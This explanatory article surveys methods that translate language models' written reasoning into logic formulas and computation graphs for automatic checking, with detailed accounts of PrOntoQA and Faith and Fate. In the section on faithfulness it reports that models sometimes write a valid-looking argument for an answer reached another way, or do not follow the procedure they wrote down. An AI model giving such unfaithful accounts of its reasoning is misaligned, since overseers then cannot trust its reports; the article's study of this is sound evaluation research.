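# Translating AI Models' Written Reasoning into Logic, Computation Graphs and Causal Graphs to Check It

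## From written reasoning to something a program can check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a rationale, and one unit of it a step. A person can check a rationale for mistakes, but this is slow, and no program has an exact test for ordinary prose. One family of methods therefore translates the prose into a formal object that a program can check with exact tests, such as a set of logical formulas or a graph of intermediate results. Much of the literature calls this translation autoformalization.

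Suppose a model receives three facts: everyone in the chess club is a student, every student has a library card, and Ana is in the chess club. The question is whether Ana has a library card. The model writes:

> Ana is in the chess club. Everyone in the chess club is a student, so Ana is a student. Everyone with a library card is a student. Therefore Ana has a library card.

The answer is right, but the third sentence is wrong. It reverses the second fact, even though a retired teacher could also hold a card under the given facts. The fourth sentence does not follow from the first three, because a rule about card holders does not establish that every student holds a card. A grader who only compares the final answer with a key gives this rationale full marks. The reversed rule would produce a wrong answer if someone asked whether a particular card holder is a student.

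Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 hard physics questions. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, but 24 of these contained an error in the reasoning. Checking only the final answers would therefore catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and miss the other 24. Most of the 24 errors did little harm because the model later corrected them, they were in a side remark, or they didn't affect the result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions. One of these was about whether a mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. The model correctly said that the frequency goes down, but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The correct reason is that the mute adds mass.

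Two cases in 237, all from physics, are not enough to estimate how common this is. They do suggest that when a strong model gets the answer right, a step-by-step check will mostly find errors that the answer did not depend on. The stronger reason for checking steps may be that there is often no answer key. Hegde (2026) points out in *Detection Is Not Enough* that once a model is in everyday use, nobody has a reference solution, and the rationale is the main evidence for judging the answer.

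In all of these methods, a program or a second model splits the rationale into steps, translates each step into a formal object, runs a check on it and reports which step failed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) has the plainest notation for this. An ordinary rationale is a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and the checked version is s₁, f₁, v₁, s₂, f₂, v₂, …, where fᵢ is the formal version of sᵢ and vᵢ is the verdict on it. That design returns the verdicts to the model while it is still writing, whereas other systems check the rationale only after it is complete.

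### Formulas, entailment and solvers

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects. It has names for objects (ana), predicates for their properties and relations (Student, Card), and connectives such as → ("if … then"), ∧ ("and") and ¬ ("not"). It also has two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Two sentences from the example look like this:

- "Every student has a library card" becomes ∀x (Student(x) → Card(x)).
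- "Everyone with a library card is a student" becomes ∀x (Card(x) → Student(x)).

The English sentences use nearly the same words, so a tired reader could confuse them. The formulas differ in the order of the two predicates around the arrow, which a program will always detect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* entry describes a problem for a reasoning program as a conclusion and a collection of statements, or premises, that give the relevant information. The premises entail the conclusion if it is true in every situation where they are all true. There are usually infinitely many situations, so a program can't check them one by one. Instead, a solver, which is a program that tries to decide whether a set of formulas can all be true together, adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Premises Γ entail a conclusion q exactly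 when Γ together with ¬q is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes them all true.

To check the claim that Ana is a student, the solver assumes the opposite, ¬Student(ana). The facts include Chess(ana) and ∀x (Chess(x) → Student(x)), which together give Student(ana). This contradicts the assumption, so the facts entail the claim. *Propositional Logic*, a guide to the solver Z3, uses the same method to prove that implications can be chained, so that p → q and q → r together entail p → r.

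The third sentence of the rationale fares differently. Its negation is ∃x (Card(x) ∧ ¬Student(x)): someone has a card and is not a student. The solver can build a situation in which this and all the facts are true. Ana is in the club, is a student and has a card, while Ben has a card and is neither a student nor in the club. So the facts do not entail the sentence. They do not rule it out either, since a world containing only Ana would make it true. Telling these cases apart takes two tests, one with the negated claim and one with the claim itself:

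| Premises plus the negated claim | Premises plus the claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| cannot all be true | can all be true | entailed |
| can all be true | cannot all be true | contradicted |
| can all be true | can all be true | neither |
| cannot all be true | cannot all be true | the premises contradict each other |

A system that runs only the first test will misjudge the case in the last row, because contradictory premises entail every claim. This case occurs in practice. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), a language model acting as judge identified contradictory premises in seven of 203 English logic problems from FOLIO, a standard collection.

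"Neither" also needs care, because it may mean only that no proof was found. Kim and colleagues had models write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every inference in it is correct. The procedure is to translate the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, try to prove the theorem or its negation, and report True, False or, if neither proof succeeds, Uncertain. If the model misses an existing proof, the problem is therefore labelled Uncertain, just like one whose premises don't settle the conclusion. A solver that produces Ben does prove that the conclusion doesn't follow, because Ben is a counterexample. But solvers can also fail to reach an answer. *Z3 API in Python* notes that Z3 can return "unknown" as well as "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". In full first-order logic, no program can correctly decide every input.

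Whether a step passes also depends on which premises the checker supplies. The final sentence about Ana's card passes if the checker supplies the three original facts, because they entail it whatever the model wrote in between, but it fails if the checker supplies only the model's own earlier sentences. *LogicTrack* (2026) handles this by keeping a running store. It splits each new step into parts, including the conclusion, translates them for a solver and tests for entailment. It adds the conclusion to the store for use in later steps only if the conclusion passes.

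### Graphs without cycles

Some rationales are more like calculations than arguments, and a graph suits them better. A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows, called edges. It is acyclic if no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. When a graph of reasoning is acyclic, no step depends on itself, so a program can process every input before the result that uses it.

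Hegde gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the problem asks how much she makes. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small, old model, wrote 16 × 3 = 48, then 48 − 3 = 45, then 45 − 4 = 41, then 2 × 41 = 82. In a computation graph, nodes hold values and edges show what each value came from. The graph of this answer has edges from 16 and 3 to 48, from 48 and 3 to 45, and so on down to 82. Each node is correct given the nodes that feed it, but the final answer should be 18.

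A program that recomputes every node finds no fault here, because the mistake lies in which numbers the model chose to combine. To detect it, the program needs a correct graph for comparison or other evidence from outside the rationale. Hegde found that 67.1% of the model's wrong solutions contained no false equation. A detector trained on internal signs of error flagged 12% of the solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan, a lower share than the 18.3% it flagged among correct solutions. The model solved 27.8% of the questions at its first attempt, so these proportions may not hold for current systems, but any model that carries out a wrong plan with correct arithmetic will leave no false equation to find.

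Nodes can also stand for whole steps, with edges to the earlier steps each one relies on. This dependency graph lets a checker distinguish a bad inference from a good one that relies on a bad premise from an earlier step. In a causal graph, the nodes are variables in the world, and an edge means that one variable directly affects another.

### How this family compares with other ways to evaluate reasoning

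*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) surveys methods for studying how language models reason and sorts them into four groups. Conclusion-based evaluation looks at final answers, which is easy to automate and repeat but offers limited insight. Rationale-based evaluation examines the written reasoning. Interactive evaluation puts follow-up questions or objections to the model, which is flexible but expensive and hard to standardize. Mechanistic evaluation studies the model's internal activity, which takes a lot of computation, and its results may not carry over to other models.

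Mondorf and Plank class translation into formal objects as a rationale-based method, which they call structured parsing. Their examples of these objects include first-order logic, as in work on the PrOntoQA logic problems; computation graphs, as in the study *Faith and Fate*; and causal graphs. Other rationale-based methods score qualities such as consistency numerically, or have people or other models read the rationales. In their comparison, rationale-based methods are generally difficult to automate and scale. Parsing removes much of that difficulty, but only if the rationales follow "a highly consistent format", either because the problems are highly structured or because the researchers steer the model's style.

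The condition makes sense for a parser that uses fixed patterns, because a pattern that recognizes "everyone with a library card is a student" will miss "you can't get a card unless you're enrolled". Newer systems such as *LogicTrack* translate with a language model, which can handle both wordings. The format can therefore be less strict, but the model can make mistakes in the translation.

Once the reasoning has been translated, checking it requires criteria. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that evaluators used inconsistent standards and proposed four criteria for judging a step.

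**Factuality** is whether a reliable source supports the information in a step. If a document gives Einstein's year of birth as 1879 and the step gives 1789, the step fails. A formal check can catch this error if the translated premises include the source. It can't use facts that nobody wrote down, and everyday knowledge is the hardest case.

**Validity** means that the step contains no logical error. Depending on the task, this means that earlier steps entail it, that they at least do not contradict it, or that its calculation is correct. A solver tests validity directly, and the four-sentence rationale about Ana fails that test.

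**Coherence** is whether earlier steps have supplied what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step supplied 42. In a graph, the problem appears as a node with no incoming arrow. Lee and Hockenmaier say that how much a writer may leave out is subjective. They cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one dataset marks as a necessary step and another does not.

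**Utility** is whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. In a game where the player must make 24 from four numbers, 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if it belongs to a solution, and a program can look that up only if it has the solutions. A step can be valid without being useful, as when a true remark doesn't help to solve the problem, and a wrong step may still lead to the right answer.

Formal checks are therefore best at testing validity, and can partly test the other criteria if given extra material. Lee and Hockenmaier note that when the correct solution is a graph, a program can assess factuality, coherence and utility by comparing the reasoning with that graph, but that this does not extend to commonsense questions or to mathematics much beyond word problems. In 2025 they knew of no attempt to apply the approach to harder first-order logic problems or to mathematics in proof assistants,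 though by 2026 work had begun to fill this gap.

Two further properties help in comparing methods. *Granularity* is how small a unit a check examines and how specific a fault it can identify. *SymStep* (2026) contrasts checking each step with older systems that translate a whole problem at once and pass it to a solver. Given the facts about Ana, such a system would correctly answer that she has a card but miss the reversed rule, because it does not examine the rationale. Finer units have a drawback, since even careful readers disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between language models, the two agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time.

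*Coverage* is the share and variety of rationales that a method can translate and reach a verdict on. A strict parser may be almost perfect on the text it accepts but give no verdict on the rest, so its accuracy means little unless its coverage is also known. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a program to check quantitative content and a language model to audit content that is hard to formalize. This raises coverage, but the verdicts are not all equally strong.

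### Three questions about a passed check

A passed check shows that the formal object is valid, meaning that its premises entail its conclusion or that each of its nodes follows from its inputs. It doesn't show that the formal object means the same as the text, a property known as translation fidelity. Suppose the translator reads the model's third sentence about Ana and, out of habit or charity, reverses its direction by writing ∀x (Student(x) → Card(x)). The solver passes the step because this formula is one of the given facts, and the formal version no longer contains the model's mistake. Kim and colleagues list this reversal as "wrong direction" in their catalogue of translation errors. They stress that the validity of a proof and the accuracy of its translation are independent, and that Lean verifies only the proof.

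A passed check also doesn't establish that the text reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness, though Kim and colleagues confusingly use the same word for the accuracy of a translation. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from validity, since a model may have relied on the steps it wrote even if those steps are wrong. Models also sometimes write a valid argument for an answer they reached some other way. The researchers propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If it mostly does not, the written reasoning is weak evidence about the computation that produced the answer.

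Hegde built a related test that runs the model's written solution as a program. For the duck question, Hegde extracted a small program from the solution, changed the price in the question from $2 to $5, and ran the program with the new price, which gave 205. The model answered 450 to the changed question, so it had not followed the procedure it wrote down the first time. Hegde could construct a valid change for 937 of 1,319 questions, and the parser could read the first solution for 847 of those. Among these 847, solutions were correct 60.6% of the time when their program's output matched the model's new answer, compared with 31.6% overall. The test also rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions.

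## Logical proofs recovered with a grammar: PrOntoQA

A translation is easiest to trust when the text started out as logic. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022; ICLR 2023) introduced PrOntoQA (Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering), a set of small logic problems that a program generates and puts into simple English. A language model sees eight solved problems and one unsolved one, and it answers in the same simple English. A parser then turns its sentences back into formulas, and a checker tests each formula. The models tested are long out of date, but the study is still the clearest example of reliable parsing.

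### From an ontology to English and back

Each problem begins as an ontology, here a small set of concepts and the rules that place one under another. In one example, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and so on up to animals. A concept can also have a property, such as carnivores not being herbivorous. The ontologies are linear, meaning that their 3 to 10 concepts form a single chain with no branches.

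To make a proof, the program picks a starting concept at random and puts an individual in it: Fae is a cat. It then climbs the chain. Each move applies one rule of inference, modus ponens, which takes "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" and gives "Fae is a carnivore". Saparov and He call such a move a hop. After the required number of hops the program stops, either at a concept or at a property. A simple grammar converts the ontology into the text of the question and the proof into a model answer:

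| Sentence | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat. | cat(fae) | given |
| Cats are carnivores. | ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) | given |
| Fae is a carnivore. | carnivore(fae) | first hop |
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) | given |
| Fae is not herbivorous. | ¬herbivorous(fae) | second hop |

The question asks whether the last line is true or, in half of the problems, whether its negation is.

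The parser runs the same grammar backwards to find the formula that would have produced a given sentence. Several sentences can map to one formula, as "Every cat is a carnivore" and "Cats are carnivores" do, but no sentence maps to more than one. In ordinary English, "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" could mean that no carnivore is herbivorous or, as in "all that glitters is not gold", only that some carnivores are not. In PrOntoQA it always has the first meaning, because the grammar uses the sentence only for that meaning. Any sentence the parser accepts is therefore almost certain to be translated faithfully.

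The drawback of this certainty is that problems like Fae's largely remove the task of choosing a faithful formalization, which is part of reasoning about real text. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese benchmark whose problems start as prose, points out that text generated from logic comes with its formalization already fixed.

The generator also has to block shortcuts. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Saparov and He studied most closely, answered almost perfectly on problems without extra sentences, but it could have done so without any deduction. If the question is whether Sally is a vertebrate and only one rule mentions vertebrates, a model can answer by checking whether that rule contains "not". Saparov and He therefore added a distractor, a sentence that gives an unrelated concept the opposite property, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate".

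### Three labels for each step

The checker goes through the model's sentences in order. It tests whether each formula follows from the facts in the question and the steps already accepted, and compares the step with the generator's reference proof. It then labels each step for validity, atomicity and utility.

**Validity** has three levels. A step is *strictly valid* if the checker can prove it using only the reference proofs' two rules, stating a given fact and making a hop. It is *broadly valid* if the proof needs a stronger rule. The only stronger rule that came up combines two general statements into a third, as in "cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals, so cats are mammals." Hops alone can't prove this, because a hop always ends in a statement about an individual. Any other step is *invalid*, and a sentence that the parser can't read also counts as wrong.

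**Atomicity** is whether the step takes exactly one application of a rule. A step straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" is non-atomic because the model has not first restated the rule about cats.

**Utility** has a narrower meaning here than in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey. A step is *misleading* if its premises are in the reference proof but its conclusion is not. Every other step counts as *correct*.

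| Text so far | Next step | Validity | Atomic | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. | Fae is a carnivore. | strict | yes | correct |
| Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a mammal. | Fae is a mammal. | strict | yes | misleading |
| Fae is a cat. | Fae is a carnivore. | strict | no | correct |
| Fae is a carnivore. | Fae is a mammal. | strict | no | misleading |
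| Fae is a cat. | Every cat is not herbivorous. | broad | no | correct |
| Fae is a cat. | Every cat is a mammal. | broad | no | misleading |
| Fae is a carnivore. | Every carnivore is a cat. | invalid | – | – |

The last row shows the same reversal as the rationale about Ana's library card. Saparov and He call a step *canonical* if it is strictly valid, atomic and correct, like the one in the first row.

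Only the step that leaves the reference proof counts as misleading. If the model goes on from "Fae is a mammal" to "Fae is a vertebrate", that later step counts as correct, and can even be canonical, because it starts from a conclusion already outside the reference proof. Most of a rationale's steps can therefore be canonical even when they don't lead toward the statement to be proved.

The utility label also relies on each problem having only one proof. If a problem had a second valid proof, the checker would label any step found only in that proof as misleading.

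### When a whole proof counts as correct

A proof counts as correct if the model's steps include a path from the given facts to the right conclusion. Saparov and He defined four measures, which differ in the kinds of step they allow on that path. Suppose one model leaves out "Cats are carnivores" but otherwise follows the reference proof, and another argues that every cat is not herbivorous and applies this to Fae:

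| Measure | Steps allowed on the path | Leaves out a rule | Argues about all cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | canonical only | fails | fails |
| Skip | canonical, or strictly valid and correct but non-atomic | passes | fails |
| Broad | canonical or broadly valid | fails | passes |
| Valid | any strictly or broadly valid step | passes | passes |

None of the four measures requires every sentence to be right. A model could write "Every carnivore is a cat" in the middle of an otherwise perfect proof about Fae and still pass all four, because the conclusion doesn't depend on that sentence. The measures are a sensible way to judge whether the model has established its conclusion, but counting how often it writes something false requires the labels of the individual steps.

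### What InstructGPT got wrong

Saparov and He ran 48 experiments in September 2022, each with 400 problems, on six models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families. The problems took 1, 3 or 5 hops. Some ontologies were true, with real concepts and facts. False ones arranged real words at random, so a question might state that all mammals are cats. Fictional ones used invented words such as "wumpus", so a model had no remembered facts about them. The sentences in the question either followed the order of the proof or reversed it.

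Only the InstructGPT version text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It handled 1 and 3 hops well but had trouble with 5 hops when the sentences came in reverse order. In that setting, with fictional words, 54.5% of its proofs passed the valid measure. Saparov and He describe this result as chance level, which seems harsh, because a guesser would get half of the true-or-false answers right but would hardly ever write a complete five-hop proof.

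The individual steps were much better than the proofs. Saparov and He report that in the 5-hop fictional experiments, 93.2% of steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, and the paper also gives 93.2% for canonical steps, a narrower class than strictly valid steps. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but about nine steps in ten seem to have been valid.

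To find out why proofs failed, the researchers looked for the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. For text-davinci-002, this was most often a strictly valid, atomic, misleading step. Smaller models' first non-canonical step was more likely to be invalid or non-atomic.

One failed proof shows the pattern. Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The model correctly climbed four levels to "Alex is a dumpus". The text also said that dumpuses are not hot, so one more step would have answered the question, but the model kept climbing to vumpus and then to numpus, where the chain ends. With no rule left to apply, it made up "Numpuses are jompuses", which took it back to the bottom of the chain. It climbed again as far as zumpus, concluded that Alex was feisty, and answered "True".

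The invented rule is the only invalid inference that led the model back down, and a solver would flag it. But the proof had gone off course three sentences earlier, with a step that would pass any test of entailment. A solver can't find this kind of fault without a reference proof, just as recomputing the sums could not find the fault in LLaMA's answer about the ducks. Saparov and He conclude that the model could deduce but not plan, which is why their title calls language models greedy.

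The model sometimes returned to the correct proof path after a misleading step, but this became less likely the longer it stayed off the path. Saparov and He tried two ways of helping it, each on 100 five-hop problems. In the first, they sampled 40 rationales per problem, used the parser to group those with identical formulas, and chose the group with the highest combined probability score. This raised accuracy only from 54.5% to 56%. In the second, the solved examples in the prompt included wrong turns followed by recoveries, and accuracy was 55%. Neither difference was significant. In the incorrectly solved problems they inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so a wider search for probable text would not have helped.

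### Skipped steps and the strict measure

Low strict accuracy shows that the model departed from the format of the examples, but bad reasoning is only one possible cause. A proof fails if it has even one omission anywhere on the path. A five-hop reference proof has 11 sentences, and 2.4% of the model's steps in the 5-hop fictional experiments were non-atomic. If such steps occurred independently, about 23% of 11-sentence proofs would contain at least one, even if the model made no real mistake. People also skip steps, and hardly anyone would object to "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore" when the question states the rule about cats.

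Saparov and He reached a similar view by comparing proofs with answers. Across the 48 experiments, the share of correct true-or-false answers had little correlation with strict or broad accuracy. It correlated more strongly with the skip measure and most strongly with the valid measure, the two measures that allow a model to leave steps out.

From this they concluded that the valid measure is the best of the four and that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is weaker. They used answer accuracy to choose the proof measure, so the agreement between the two can't also show that answer accuracy measures reasoning well. The agreement also depends on the distractors, without which InstructGPT answered almost perfectly. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) provides a counterexample.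 In December 2023, GPT-4 answered 83% of its PrOntoQA questions correctly without being asked for reasoning. Its replies averaged two tokens, or word fragments, so there was almost no written reasoning to assess.

The valid measure may also be too lenient. A model that jumps from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" may have worked out the missing step silently, or it may have just remembered that cats are mammals. Text-davinci-002 did much better with true ontologies than with the others, and its accuracy there did not drop between 3 and 5 hops. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge that let it skip hops. A skipped step in a fictional problem is better evidence of deduction, because the model can't remember a made-up fact such as "a zumpus is a wumpus". The checker gives skipped steps the same label in both kinds of problem.

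### More deduction rules: PrOntoQA-OOD

In 2023 Saparov and several colleagues extended the generator beyond modus ponens in PrOntoQA-OOD ("OOD" stands for "out of demonstration"). Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, describe it as covering six deduction rules and proofs that combine them. Besides modus ponens, one rule for "and" joins two facts into one, and another separates them. A rule for "or" leads from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a cat or a dog". Proof by cases starts from "Fae is a cat or a dog" and concludes that Fae is a mammal because this follows in either case. Proof by contradiction proves a claim by deriving something impossible from its opposite.

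Proofs by cases and by contradiction are harder to check because they contain sentences that the writer only supposes. "Fae is a dog" may be valid in one branch of a proof by cases and false everywhere else. The original checker adds each accepted step to a single store, so it would let the rest of the proof use that line. To handle these proofs, a checker needs to record which assumption each line depends on.

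PrOntoQA-OOD also changed the task. *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (2025) explains that it gives a statement and asks for a proof of it, so a model can't guess between true and false. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026), which Saparov co-authored, reports that accuracy fell as the correct proof grew longer.

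Hsiao and Dutta tested small open models on the extended problems and found that success on proofs by contradiction rose sharply between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. They interpret this as a size threshold. However, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the 1.6-billion-parameter model was the much newer Stable LM 2, so differences in training could explain the jump just as well.

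### How newer models do

The original problems are now easy for recent models. McGinness and Baumgartner tested models from three periods on problems with false ontologies and distractors. GPT-3 got between 47% and 69% right, depending on the prompt. By June 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every completed question correctly under at least one prompt, and DeepSeek R1 scored between 91.7% and 97%. These problems took at most three hops, fewer than the five that InstructGPT had difficulty with. *LogicTrack* reports that, unaided, GPT-5-nano scored 100% on PrOntoQA and Gemini-2.5 scored 99%.

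Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use the term "ceiling saturation" for when the best two or three models score about 95% or more. PrOntoQA had reached that point by mid-2025, and researchers have largely moved on to harder tests for newer models. Some of those tests are now close to saturation too. *HyperLogic* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, scores 97.5% on SATBench and 100% on both ZebraLogic and TruthQuest. The same model would probably have little trouble with PrOntoQA's problems.

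Models still have this weakness in planning, but it now shows up only on much harder problems. Researchers measure the difficulty of a choice by its *lookahead*, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right next step from the wrong ones. The choice about Alex the dumpus needed a lookahead of only one. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't (2025)*, when there was more than one branch to choose from, the accuracy of o3 and DeepSeek R1 began to collapse between lookaheads of 10 and 64. With two branches, it settled at around half, the same as guessing.

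Training can raise the limit. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to pick the next step of a proof without writing anything first. It reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256 when they raised the lookahead in stages, compared with 45% for the same amount of computation without stages. Progress slowed as training went on, in a way that suggests each model has a ceiling.

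### What the grammar leaves out

Saparov and He say their analysis is limited to a single deduction rule, proofs of at most five hops and semantically simple sentences. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this kind of text controlled natural language and find it "rather inauthentic", but grant that it makes the link between words and logic clearer.

Much of what makes a rationale readable falls outside such a grammar. "Since Fae is a cat, she must eat meat" packs two statements into one sentence, uses a pronoun, and relies on the reader to connect eating meat with being a carnivore. "Wait, that's the wrong rule" is useful to a reader but can't be translated into a formula. The grammar also cannot express quantities, dates, causes or degrees of confidence.

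InstructGPT rarely strayed from the format because it was imitating eight examples. If the unreadable sentences are among the 5.9% of steps that Saparov and He counted as invalid, the parser could read at least 94% of the steps in the 5-hop fictional experiments. Because the model was copying a format, that figure is weak evidence of how well the parser would read free text.

McGinness and Baumgartner's models answered the same kind of problem in their own words, without the format, so the original parser would have marked many good proofs as wrong. McGinness and Baumgartner wrote 118 patterns to recognize the different ways of stating each fact and rule, and read the responses that the patterns could not handle, reviewing 835 by hand. The problems had no more than three hops. They still checked less than Saparov and He did. They tested whether all the required facts and rules appeared and,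 for some prompts, whether they came in the requested order, so a response could pass with a false statement in between.

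## Arithmetic and puzzles as computation graphs: Faith and Fate

To find the mistake in LLaMA-2's answer about Janet's ducks, a program would need to compare the answer with something like a correct graph. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) built correct graphs for multiplication, logic puzzles and choosing numbers from a list, and compared them with graphs of what GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote. The comparison shows whether a model made a mistake at a given step or carried it over from an earlier one.

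### The graph of 7 × 49

A computation graph describes one run of an algorithm on one input. Its source nodes, which have no incoming edges, hold the input. Every other node holds the result of applying one basic operation, called a primitive, to the values of its parents, the nodes with edges leading into it. If the parents hold u₁, …, uⱼ and the primitive is f, the node holds f(u₁, …, uⱼ). One final node holds the answer.

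Long multiplication has five primitives: multiplying two digits, adding, taking a number's last digit, taking the carry, and joining digits together. For 7 × 49 they give this graph:

| Value | Primitive | Parents | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 9 | (input) | – | 0 |
| 63 | multiply | 7 and 9 | 1 |
| 28 | multiply | 7 and 4 | 1 |
| 3 | last digit | 63 | 2 |
| 6 | carry | 63 | 2 |
| 34 | add | 28 and 6 | 3 |
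| 343 | join | 34 and 3 | 4 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. **Reasoning depth** is the highest layer number, here 4, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. **Average parallelism** is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 9/4 = 2.25.

**Reasoning width** is meant to capture how many values the solver must keep track of at once. Dziri and colleagues define it as the mode of each node's shortest distance from an input. The mode is the most common distance, but given the purpose they must mean the number of nodes at that distance. Three nodes here are at distance 0 and three (3, 6 and 34) are at distance 2, so the width is 3.

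A fourth measure, **relative information gain**, estimates how much of the answer a model could guess without doing the work. For a part of the answer Y and some part of the input X, it is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The result is 0 if X says nothing about Y and 1 if X settles it. The last digits of two numbers settle the last digit of their product: 7 × 9 ends in 3, so 7 × 49 does too. Either last digit alone scores only 0.223. For two-digit numbers, the two first digits score 0.788 for the first digit of the product, whereas the two last digits score just 0.110 for its second-to-last digit.

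A model that relied on shortcuts should therefore do well at the ends of the answer and badly in the middle. GPT-4's results fit this prediction, as it often got the first and last digits right on problems where it almost never got the whole product right.

### Making the text follow the graph

A model can explain a multiplication in many ways, so Dziri and colleagues gave models a layout to copy, called a *scratchpad*. It describes the computation graph in sentences, ordered so that every value appears before the steps that use it. In the sample for 35 × 90, one numbered step multiplies 9 by 5 to get 45, with the instruction to write down the 5 and carry the 4. Because the layout fixes which operation each sentence describes, a reader can match each written number to a node. Models learned the layout either from a few worked examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further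 training on many examples.

The scratchpad's fixed format lets a program parse a model's written calculations, as PrOntoQA's grammar did for written deductions. It also leaves the model less to plan, because it specifies which digits to multiply next.

The logic puzzles are versions of Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house in a row, along with their favorite sport, car and so on. In the computation graph, the source nodes are the clues, and each later node is a partly filled table. The only primitive is an elimination step that fills at least one cell, and the algorithm always picks the cell that needs the fewest clues.

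In the list task, the solver picks numbers with the highest total without taking two neighbors. From [3, 2, 1, 5, 2] the best choice is 3 and 5. The method is dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the results. If aᵢ is the number at position i and dpᵢ is the best total available from that position onward, then

dpᵢ = max(dpᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + dpᵢ₊₂, 0).

Working from right to left gives 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. A second pass from the left finds which numbers add up to that 8.

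### Four verdicts on a node

The verdict on a node depends on whether its value matches the correct graph and whether it follows from the inputs the model wrote, even if those inputs are wrong. Suppose a model gets one multiplication wrong and writes 7 × 4 = 27:

| The model writes | Matches the correct graph | Follows from the written inputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 + 6 = 34 (no mistake so far) | yes | yes | fully correct |
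| 7 × 4 = 27 | no | no | local error |
| 27 + 6 = 33 | no | yes | propagation error |
| 27 + 6 = 34 | yes | no | restoration error |

A node is *fully correct* only if it and all its ancestors have the right values and come from correct computations. A node has a *local error* if its inputs are right but its computation is wrong, and a *propagation error* if its computation is correct but at least one input is wrong. It has a *restoration error* if its value is right but a wrong computation produced it. If the model continues from 33, it answers 333, but if it continues from 34, it gives the right answer, 343.

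Read literally, the definitions leave some nodes unclassified. After a restored 34, the model joins 34 and 3 to get 343. That step is correct and so are both its inputs, but the wrong 27 earlier in the computation stops it from being fully correct, and none of the three error types fits. The definitions also don't cover 27 + 6 = 35, where both the input 27 and the addition are wrong, or 16 × 3 = 48 in the duck problem, which is correct arithmetic on correct inputs but doesn't belong in the solution. The scratchpad makes this last kind of mistake less likely because it prescribes the operations.

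### What the models got wrong

Dziri and colleagues tested the models on 500 problems per task between January and May 2023. Without examples, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the largest problems in all three tasks. Showing GPT-4 some scratchpads improved its accuracy at most problem sizes, but it still dropped to zero as the problems grew.

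Faith and Fate then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles with only their answers, and separately on scratchpads. The scratchpads covered multiplication of up to three digits by two. In both versions, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. Training for much longer, at a cost of about $90,000, did not help. Scratchpad training on every product up to five digits by five would have cost an estimated $700 million.

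Faith and Fate judged the nodes in the output of GPT-4, which was prompted with scratchpad examples, and GPT-3, which was trained on scratchpads. Nearly all nodes in the earliest layers were fully correct, but that share fell steeply toward zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. Restoration errors were frequent in the puzzles and lists.

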